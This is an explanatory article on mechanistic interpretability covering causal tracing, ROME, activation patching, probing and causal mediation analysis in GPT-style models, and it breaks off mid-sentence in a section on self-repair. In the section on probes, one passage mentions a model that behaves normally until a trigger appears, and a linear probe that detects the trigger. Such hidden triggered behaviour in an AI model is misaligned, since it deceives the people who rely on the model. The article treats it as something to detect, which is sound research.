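# Locating facts in transformers with causal tracing and ROME, and testing mechanisms with causal abstraction

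## Facts, transformer layers and interventions

Causal tracing, ROME and causal abstraction are methods for finding out how a neural network produces its output. All three rely on intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network, lets the computation continue, and compares the result with the unaltered network's output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Much of the work on them concerns language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT.

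*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines where a language model carries a fact while it processes a sentence, and where it stores that fact among its weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The paper introduces causal tracing and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to test whether a network solves its task by a particular algorithm. The test is based on a formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one.

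### A prompt on its way through a transformer

A language model of the GPT family takes a piece of text and gives, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model is autoregressive, meaning that each prediction depends only on the text to its left. To write a longer passage, it appends one predicted entry and runs again. Meng and colleagues use "The Space Needle is in downtown" as one of their prompts, for which the correct continuation is "Seattle".

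The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. On Meng and colleagues' slides, the prompt has seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The tower's name takes up three of them, and the last, "le", means almost nothing by itself. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position in the text.

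The model passes this row of vectors through a series of layers that all have the same design, and a network of this design is called a transformer. Each layer produces a new vector at every position, and the vector at position *i* after layer *l* is the hidden state h(i,l). The hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has 48 layers, so this seven-token prompt produces 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states.

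A layer does not overwrite the state it receives. It adds two vectors to it:

h(i,l) = h(i,l−1) + a(i,l) + m(i,l)

If hidden states had only two entries, with h(i,l−1) = (1.0, 0.5), a(i,l) = (0.2, −0.5) and m(i,l) = (−0.2, 1.0), the new state would be their sum, (1.0, 1.0). Real states have many more entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

The term a(i,l) is the contribution of attention, the only route by which one position can affect another. Each attention head in the layer scores position *i* against only itself and the positions to its left, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum transformed copies of the states at those positions. The heads work in parallel, and the layer adds their results to get a(i,l).

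The term m(i,l) comes from the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), a small feed-forward network that the layer applies to each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

m(i,l) = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( a(i,l) + h(i,l−1) ) )

Here γ rescales the sum of the old state and the attention contribution, the matrix W_fc maps the result to a longer vector, σ applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and the matrix W_proj maps the vector back to the length of a hidden state. GPT-J, the other model on which Meng and colleagues tested ROME, instead computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP's input does not include a(i,l). Several newer models use more elaborate MLPs.

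The model computes its prediction only from the last layer's hidden state at the last position, which in the example is the state above "downtown". Attention must therefore carry the information that makes the model answer "Seattle" and not "Chicago" from the three positions of "Space Needle" to position 7, either directly or through the positions between. Because attention cannot look at later positions, the states above "le" are the same whether the sentence continues with "is in downtown" or "was designed by". Anything the model computes about the Space Needle at that position therefore cannot depend on whether the sentence is about its location or its designer.

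Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the state equals the token's initial vector plus all the attention and MLP contributions made at that position so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats it as a channel that all the components share. Because the contributions are added together, it is easy to isolate one and change it. But they are not independent, since each layer computes its own contributions from the states that earlier layers produced, and a change at one point of the grid can spread to everything above it and to its right.

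### What it means for a model to know a fact

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle) or (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). Knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and their relations, store facts in this form. The form is convenient because a sentence template can turn any subject and relation into a prompt.

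Researchers need a checkable definition of when a model "knows" a triple, and the usual one goes back to Petroni and colleagues in 2019. Under this definition, which *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) uses, a model knows a fact if the object it predicts for the prompt is the true one. The definition makes no claim about belief or understanding.

The test is easy to run, but *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that a model may complete one sentence correctly and get another with the same meaning wrong. It also asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he resides in Miami. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses a stricter definition, measuring knowledge by the model's ability to score any correct answer ("NYC" as well as "New York City") above any plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased. That definition depends on the scoring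 method, since there are several ways to get a score out of a model.

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) separates knowing that Paris is France's capital from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Meng and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing a fact from saying it, and they propose two signs that a model knows a fact that has been edited into it. The edit should generalise, so if the model now places the Eiffel Tower in a new city, it should also give travel directions to that city. The edit should also be specific, so the model should still place other landmarks where it did before. Specificity matters because a model that answered "piano" to every question about musicians would be right about the pianist Edmund Neupert without knowing anything about him.

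The weak definition is enough for following one prompt through the grid, since the model completes the sentence correctly and something inside it must account for that. But the definition is nearly useless for testing a claim that someone has changed what a model knows, because a model can learn to repeat one new sentence without any of its other answers changing.

### Reading a state with a probe

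When the model completes a prompt correctly, researchers can look for the city in the grid of hidden states by training a classifier, called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on many inputs, save the hidden states from a chosen layer, and label each state with the property of interest, here the landmark's city. They then train a separate, usually simple, classifier to predict the label from the state. If it predicts well on new inputs, the state contains information about the property.

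A probe's accuracy, such as the 87.8% in Belinkov's example, means little on its own, because probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly labelled inputs as a control, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference selectivity. If a probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success would come from its own capacity to memorise. Nonlinear probes tend to show low selectivity, and many researchers prefer linear ones. Others argue that only the most powerful probe gives a fair estimate of how much information a state holds.

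Even a perfect probe would not settle the main question of whether the model uses what the probe finds. The probe is a separate classifier, trained after the model, and plays no part in computing the model's answer. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues built training data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting model's states.

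Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has three internal units and adds three numbers, x, y and z.

| Unit | Computes | Value on (1, 2, 3) | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | x + y + z | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | z | 3 | 0 |

A probe on unit 1 recovers x + y without error, and a probe on unit 3 recovers z, but neither unit affects the output, which equals the value of unit 2. Someone who saw only the probe results could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network adds x and y and then adds z.

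Overwriting the units exposes this at once. On the input (4, 5, 6) unit 1 has the value 9. If one runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and forces unit 1 to 9, the output stays at 6. Unit 2 has the value 15 on (4, 5, 6), and forcing it to 15 during the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the output to 15. (Geiger and colleagues also compared probes with interventions on a full-sized language model, BERT.)

Probes are still useful. Barez and colleagues recommend using them to generate hypotheses that an intervention can then test. They also describe a case where it was enough to know that the information was present. The model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in its input, and a simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. Detecting the trigger this way does not require knowing the mechanism, but explaining how a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle does.

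### Replacing a state

An intervention replaces the value a network computed for an internal variable with one the researcher chooses, and everything downstream then runs as usual. This is difficult or impossible in most sciences. Geiger and colleagues note that it is unusually easy in neural networks because they are closed systems in which a researcher can observe and set every value.

Finally, the experimenter must choose the new value. Setting a hidden state to zero is the crudest option. Amnesic probing is gentler and removes only the direction that a probe relies on. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the probe reads the first entry, the new state is (0, 4). If the model's performance then drops, the model was using the removed information, provided the intervention did not also remove other information. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues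 warn, the model may have used another copy of the information elsewhere in the network.

Zeroing a whole state is flawed for a different reason, because it removes all the information in the state at once. The states above "The Colosseum is in" encode, among other things, that the sentence is English, that it is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends a replacement that changes only one of these. Researchers can take such a replacement from another run of the same model.

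Activation patching means running a model on one input while replacing an internal state with the value that state had on another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which traces the technique to 2020 work by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, illustrates it with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one internal state. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the state at the corresponding point with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute from there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt gives "Rome" a probability of 0.80 and "Paris" 0.02, and that the patched run gives "Rome" 0.15 and "Paris" 0.60. This would show that the saved state carried information about the landmark or its city and that the rest of the network used it, whereas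 a probe could show only that the state carried the information.

The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that patching in states from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the prompt. If the prompts differed only in saying "city of" or "country of", the experiment would instead show which part of the model selects the attribute of the Colosseum to recall.

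Some patches succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to facts. Replacing the last position's state after the last layer always produces the other prompt's answer, because that state determines the model's prediction. Replacing the state at the opening "The" never changes the answer, because both prompts begin with that word and their states there are identical. The informative results come from patches between these two extremes.

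*PatchLens* (2026), which describes an interface for teaching patching to non-experts, cautions that a single successful patch does not establish that the information is stored only at the patched site, or that the site matters for a different pair of prompts. To investigate either question, a researcher has to sweep the grid, patching one state at a time over many prompts and recording how much the answer changes. Causal tracing is a sweep of this kind that uses a damaged version of the prompt instead of a prompt about a second landmark, and it reports the change as an indirect effect. A sweep helps identify which sites matter, but to test a claim about the algorithm, the researcher also has to work out beforehand which answer each patched run should give if the claim is true.

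## How causal tracing measures the effect of one internal state

Causal tracing borrows its measures from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods that divide a treatment's effect among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the total effect, which combines the drug's own action with the aspirin's.

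### Direct and indirect effects

The aspirin here is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Let Y(d, a) be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, where d is 1 with the drug and 0 without it, and a is the amount of aspirin. Let A(1) be the aspirin this patient takes when treated, and A(0) the amount when untreated. Then:

total effect = Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

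natural direct effect = Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))

The direct effect is the effect the drug would have if the patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving the patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the direct effect before Pearl's paper, in 1992, under the name "pure direct effect".

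The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a drug that helps a patient only if there is aspirin in the body, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient. The two effects always add up to the total in a linear model, but a transformer is not linear.

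Medical researchers can rarely measure natural effects because they cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Activation patching avoids this problem in neural networks because the same sentence can go through the model with and without a change. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this approach to study gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

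Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect of one neuron (a single entry in a hidden state) by keeping "nurse" in the sentence and giving the neuron the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". They also measured the indirect effects of attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

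### The three runs

Meng and colleagues apply the same definitions to facts. The intact subject is the treatment, and a subject obscured by noise counts as no treatment. The outcome is the probability of the correct object, and the mediator is one hidden state. Each measurement compares three runs.

In the clean run, the model processes the ordinary prompt and the researcher saves every hidden state. P(o) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct object o.

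In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, before the first layer. Meng and colleagues draw the noise from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent token identity). They don't add noise to the other words, so the input still indicates that the answer should be a city, but much of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns is lost. The probability of the correct object in this run is written P*(o).

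In the third run, called corrupted-with-restoration, the model processes the noisy prompt again, but at one position *i* and one layer *l* the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. All later computation runs normally. For example, the restored state might be the one at "le" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", at layer 15. The states at "Space" and "Need" stay corrupted because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The states at "is", "in" and "downtown" can draw on the clean state from the next layer onwards, so any information the model recovers about the tower comes through that one vector.

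The two quantities are differences between these probabilities:

TE = P(o) − P*(o)

IE = P*(o, with clean h(i,l)) − P*(o)

The second is Pearl's natural indirect effect, in which the input stays in its untreated condition (here, noisy) while the mediator (the chosen state) takes the value it has under treatment. One can also compute a direct effect, through everything except the chosen state, but Meng and colleagues found it noisy and uninformative.

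*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) plots a trace for "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noisy one, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.600 (an invented number), that state's indirect effect would be 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599. The paper also uses a fractional version, the indirect effect divided by the total effect, which here would be 0.599/0.922, or about 0.65. The fraction makes facts comparable when the model gives some correct answers a much higher probability than others. An indirect effect is negative if restoring the state makes the correct answer less likely than it was with the noise alone.

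A full trace of one prompt repeats the third run for every hidden state in the grid, and for each draw of the noise.

### A thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. They took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, their dataset for testing edits, and had the model continue each prompt with its most probable token at every step. They kept the cases in which the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and used the text up to that object as the final prompt. The correct token was always the model's first choice, but its average probability was 27.0%. Adding noise reduced this to 8.47%, averaged over ten draws per prompt. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points, so the averages below are much smaller than any figure in the Space Needle example.

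Besides whole hidden states, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored the attention and MLP contributions, a(i,l) and m(i,l). Restoring a single layer's contribution generally had a negligible effect, so the paper restored the contributions of ten adjacent layers at once.

| What they restored | Where | Layers restored | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 1 | 8.7 |
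| MLP contributions | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Attention contributions | Last subject token | 10 | 1.6 |
| Attention contributions | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | 10 | 8.0 |

The 8.0 comes from subtracting the corrupted probability from the 16.5% that the model reached after the restoration. (For the hidden state at layer 15, an appendix to the paper gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which does not fit the reported 8.7 points, since 8.47 + 8.7 is about 17.2. The same 15.0% appears for the MLP contributions, where it does fit.)

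Restoring one vector out of several hundred thus recovers almost half of what the noise removed. At the same token, restoring the MLP contributions recovers about four times as much as restoring the attention contributions. These two results are comparable because both involve ten layers. Comparing 6.6 with 8.7 is unfair because 6.6 comes from ten layers' contributions, while 8.7 comes from a single state that already contains all earlier contributions. Hase and colleagues also found that effects grow when the window includes more layers.

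Averaging at a fixed place understates the effect for individual facts, because the best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective window of MLP contributions separately for each text, the average probability rose from 15.0% to 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%. Picking the most effective single state on the last subject token gave 19.5%. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements inflates such numbers somewhat, but the increase for the MLP windows is large.

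### The early site and the late site

The strong effects cluster at two sites in the grid. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers. The early site is at the last token of the subject, in early to middle layers.

The late site was bound to appear, because the final-layer state at the last position determines the prediction, so restoring it always recovers the full clean probability. Restoration also works well a few layers lower, because attention has already carried most of the relevant information to that position. The only open question is how many layers down the late site begins.

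The architecture does not guarantee the early site. The model could have sent information from "Space", "Need" and "le" to the end of the sentence separately, or combined it at a later word such as "is". In either case, restoring a single state above "le" would not have recovered much of the probability of "Seattle". Restoring the initial vector of "le" cannot help much, since the two more informative tokens are still noisy. If restoring the state at layer 15 does recover the probability, the model must have already gathered enough information about the tower in that state for the later layers to produce "Seattle".

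Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, to test whether restoration works best at the last subject token merely because it is the last token with noise on it. The effects shrank somewhat but stayed concentrated on the last subject token, and the MLP contributions there remained important.

Some individual facts differ from the average. When the model recalled that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, it relied on the state above "Mitsubishi", while the last token, "Electric", had little effect. For "Windows Media Player", "Windows" mattered most. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, "Madame" mattered most, which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title and had little information about the woman. In another case, no part of the subject's name mattered much, and the model seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing" elsewhere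 in the prompt. All of these count as correct completions, so a sample of "known" facts includes some correct guesses.

### Cutting the MLPs out of the path

Restoring a state low in the network changes everything that the later layers compute from it. If the state above "le" at layer 5 has an effect, it could already contain what the rest of the model needs to produce "Seattle", or it could contain only the tower's identity, with the MLPs in later layers adding the rest. The ordinary trace gives the same number in both cases.

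Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities by preventing the MLPs from responding to the restored state:

1. They ran the model on the noisy prompt and saved every MLP contribution at the last subject token.
2. They ran the noisy prompt again and restored one clean hidden state at that token, as in an ordinary trace.
3. In this second run, they forced each MLP at that token to output the contribution saved in step 1. Attention continued to work normally and could read the restored state.
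4. They computed the indirect effect and compared it with the one from the ordinary trace. They repeated this for every layer.

A small calculation shows what to expect if the MLPs add something essential. Suppose each state is a single number, attention adds nothing, and the state after layer 5 is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Together, the MLPs in layers 6 to 20 add 3 if they start from the clean state and nothing if they start from the corrupted one. In an ordinary trace, restoring the clean state after layer 5 gives 2 + 3 = 5 after layer 20. With the MLPs frozen at their corrupted outputs, it gives only 2 + 0 = 2. Restoring the clean state after layer 20 gives 5 whether or not the MLPs are frozen.

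GPT-2 XL behaved this way. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs, states in the lowest layers lost their effect while states in higher layers kept nearly all of theirs, with the transition in the middle layers. They saw no such transition when they instead froze the attention contributions at that token.

The earlier experiment showed that restoring ten clean MLP contributions can bring back part of the answer in an otherwise corrupted run. Freezing the MLPs also shows that an early state depends on them for its effect. Pearl had already described the general calculation as a path-specific effect, in which a change travels along some paths while the others keep their untreated values.

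A weakness of this design is that freezing the MLPs interferes less when the restored state is at a higher layer. GPT-2 XL's layers run from 0 to 47, so a state restored at layer 2 has 45 MLPs above it, while one restored at layer 30 has only 17. The gap between the two traces therefore has to close near the top, whatever the MLPs do. The frozen outputs can also affect the result themselves, because they come from a scrambled name and the model has to combine them with a clean state, which never happens in ordinary use. The attention control partly addresses this weakness, since the number of frozen attention contributions falls in the same way but the gap follows a different pattern.

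*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The gap between the ordinary and the severed trace was large in the early layers and shrank after layer 8, and the paper identified layers 3 to 8 as the critical range of MLPs.

### Other models and another method

Meng and colleagues also ran ordinary traces on GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which range from 334 million to 20 billion parameters. For the two largest models, they adjusted the noise to the size of the embeddings and dropped prompts where the model predicted a different object. The early site appeared in every model, and the MLPs played a large role, but the peak layer varied.

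In the larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that the models, having fewer layers, may have to gather the subject's name within one or two of them. In GPT-NeoX, restoring a state before the last subject token could reduce the probability of the correct answer.

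*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared factual recall in GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models, which have similar designs. It found that in the Qwen-based models, the attention modules in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. The dominance of MLPs in GPT-2 XL therefore does not hold for all language models that predict text from left to right.

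Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, an older method for estimating how much a state matters. It takes the gradient of the output, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the state, and adds it up in small steps from a baseline to the state's actual value (they used 50 steps). On the same example facts, the maps were scattered and didn't single out the last subject token or the middle-layer MLPs. Meng and colleagues conclude that causal tracing is more informative about the large-scale organisation of recall. That may be right, but they compared pictures for a handful of facts, and nobody had an independent record of where the model recalls those facts to check either method against.

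### Reading an indirect effect

The indirect effects of different states need not add up to the total effect, so the 8.7 points at layer 15 can't be read as that state's share of the fact, with the other 9.9 points belonging to the rest of the network. For example, in a prompt with a total effect of 0.9, two states might both have to be clean for the model to answer correctly. Restoring either one alone then has no effect, and their indirect effects sum to 0. If restoring either one is enough, each has an indirect effect of 0.9, and they sum to 1.8.

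The separate effects of several states can add up to more or less than their joint effect. Neighbouring layers above the same token hold much the same information, because each layer only adds to the state before it, so summing their effects counts that information repeatedly. MLP contributions have almost no effect individually but a considerable effect in groups of ten. In a more extreme case, Vig and colleagues found that the separate indirect effects of GPT-2 XL's neurons on gender bias summed to 2.9, whereas changing all the neurons together had an effect of 225.2. For attention heads, the sum was much closer to the joint effect, differing by between 0.7% and 11.3% in the GPT-2 models tested. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant, unless the experimenter has also tested it in combination with others.

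An indirect effect also concerns a state, which exists only while the model processes a particular prompt. Facts persist between prompts because of the weights, which causal tracing does not change. Restoring the state above "le" at layer 15 shows that what the model has accumulated there is enough to raise the probability of "Seattle". It does not show which of the layers up to that point supplied the decisive part, or whether the state already contained the city's name or weights in later layers supplied it. The severed-MLP experiment narrows this down to a range of MLPs, and Meng and colleagues proposed from this that middle-layer MLPs store facts. Their hypothesis is about weights, however, so it needs evidence from weights. Hase and colleagues treat where the model's states carry a fact and where to change its weights as separate questions.

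## How the choice of corruption, metric and direction changes a trace

Meng and colleagues obscured the subject with noise, measured the probability of the correct answer, and restored clean states in a corrupted run. Other researchers have made each of these choices differently, and some got different results from the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several of the options in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

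### Noise or another subject

Instead of adding noise, a researcher can swap in another subject, as in the patch between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The two names need the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such prompt pairs from Meng and colleagues' data, for example "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They also ran the noise procedure on the same facts.

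In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP contributions at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. When they swapped in a different subject, the peak barely stood out, whichever metric they used. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. This weakens the evidence that the middle-layer MLPs are special, but the experiment covers only MLP contributions, so it doesn't show how well restoring a whole hidden state at the early site recovers the answer after a swap.

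Part of the gap may arise because noise damages everything the name conveys, including that Wagner is an athlete, while a swap preserves whatever Wagner and Shula have in common.

Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that do this, including three "name movers", which attend to a name from the last position and copy it into the prediction. On intact sentences, the name movers give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the name movers' attention to the two names switched. When they added noise to the second "John"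 instead, the name movers split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then recovered only about half of the model's preference for the right name, whereas it recovered all of it when the name had been replaced.

Swapping tokens sometimes produces sharper peaks than adding noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers produced peaks up to four times as concentrated as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. The results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed at least two of the three name movers under every method and metric, while corrupting the two names in the opening clause found all three in five of the six combinations of method and metric.

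The amount of noise also matters. With slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still complete the prompt correctly, and with a lot, it may stop producing sensible text. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), noise led to repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases. This affects any result expressed as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, because the corrupted run is then gibberish. The paper's structural findings stayed the same in a repeat of the core measurements that used neutral words instead of noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject for a counterpart wherever possible, and using noise when there is no suitable one.

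### Probability or logit difference

Before it produces probabilities, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit. The probability of a token is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only "Seattle" and "Chicago" are serious candidates, and let d be the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Chicago". Then:

P(Seattle) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

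| Logit difference d | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% |
| −4 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 98.2% |

An effect measured in probability depends heavily on how badly the corruption had already damaged the answer. A patch that adds 4 to the logit difference d raises the answer's probability by less than 2 points if the corrupted run starts at d = −8, and by 48 points if it starts at d = −4. Logits are the more natural unit here because the last hidden state is a sum of contributions and, apart from a final rescaling, each contribution adds a fixed amount to d.

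This bears directly on the early site. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP contributions at the last subject token, over all layers, and divided by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption and logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger total. So, at least for MLP contributions, the last subject token stands out partly because effects are measured in probability.

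Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. After a swap in the John and Mary task, the original answer had an average probability of only 3%. One head known to suppress the correct name lowered this by 2.2 points, which was most of the possible drop but still missed the detection threshold. Logit difference has no lower limit, and measuring it did reveal the head.

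The logit difference rises when the correct answer's logit goes up or the rival's goes down. After a swap, the model favours the rival, so a patch that merely disrupts the model can look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, made this check for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs ("experts") and uses only a few of them for any one token. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the metric was the logit of "Virginia" minus that of "Milan". Restoring one expert's contribution in Qwen3 raised the difference by 0.463 on average over the test facts, with 0.394 coming from the correct answer's rise and 0.069 from the rival's decline. The gain was therefore mostly a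 real recovery, but it never made the correct answer the model's top prediction, so a metric that counted only top predictions would have shown no effect.

### Windows of several layers

Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of ten MLP layers at once because restoring just one had so little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. With the original noise corruption and probability metric, restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the corresponding sums of single-layer effects.

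Because probability is a nonlinear function of the logit difference, restoring several layers together can raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate gains, even when the layers act independently. Suppose that five layers each add 0.8 to the logit difference and that the corrupted run starts at −4. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 1.8% to 3.9%, a gain of 2.1 points, so the separate gains sum to about 10.6 points. Restoring all five together brings the difference to 0 and the probability to 50%, a gain of 48.2 points.

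That can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across their combinations of metric, corruption and window size. They suggest that restoring a block of layers keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that the layers together perform a step that none performs alone. In either case, the result describes the whole window and can't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

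Lu and colleagues found the same problem within a single layer. Restoring the whole expert block at layer 44 of Qwen3 raised the logit difference by 0.901, and one expert accounted for about half of that. In Mixtral, restoring the block at layer 19 raised it by 0.457, but the expert they had singled out contributed only 0.099, less than the other active expert. Restoring the two active experts together raised it more than restoring other pairs, so the effect in Mixtral could be traced to that pair but not to the singled-out expert.

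### Restoring or corrupting

Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run, which practitioners call denoising. It tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the answer back. One can also put corrupted states into a clean run, or noising, which tests whether the state is necessary for keeping the answer. (The names apply even if the corruption is a swap and involves no noise.)

These are different properties. Suppose components A, B and C are each 1 when they carry the right information and 0 otherwise, and only C is connected to the output. All three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C is either an AND gate, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1, or an OR gate, which is 1 when at least one of them is 1.

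| Intervention | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | C stays 0 | C becomes 1 |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | C becomes 0 | C stays 1 |

Restoring A has no effect at the AND gate because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A has no effect at the OR gate because B still works. The same holds for B, so although either test finds C, a researcher who only restores will miss both inputs of an AND gate, and one who only corrupts will miss both inputs of an OR gate.

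*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word destroys the answer. In a corrupted run, however, the neuron is the only one whose clean value restores the answer on its own, because that value already reflects the clean values of everything that feeds into it. A successful restoration therefore identifies a point that carries enough information to produce the answer, but it can miss most of the components that put the information there.

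*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind of gate, in which the inputs add up, and finds that either direction detects its inputs. Comparing the results from both directions can then show which kind of gate is present, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this comparison to sort a model's connections by gate type.

### Self-repair

Corrupting or removing a component can understate how much the model needs it, because later components often compensate for part of the damage, an effect known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's attention contribution at the last position with contributions from other prompts, and measured how much every later layer added to the logit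 of the model's original answer.

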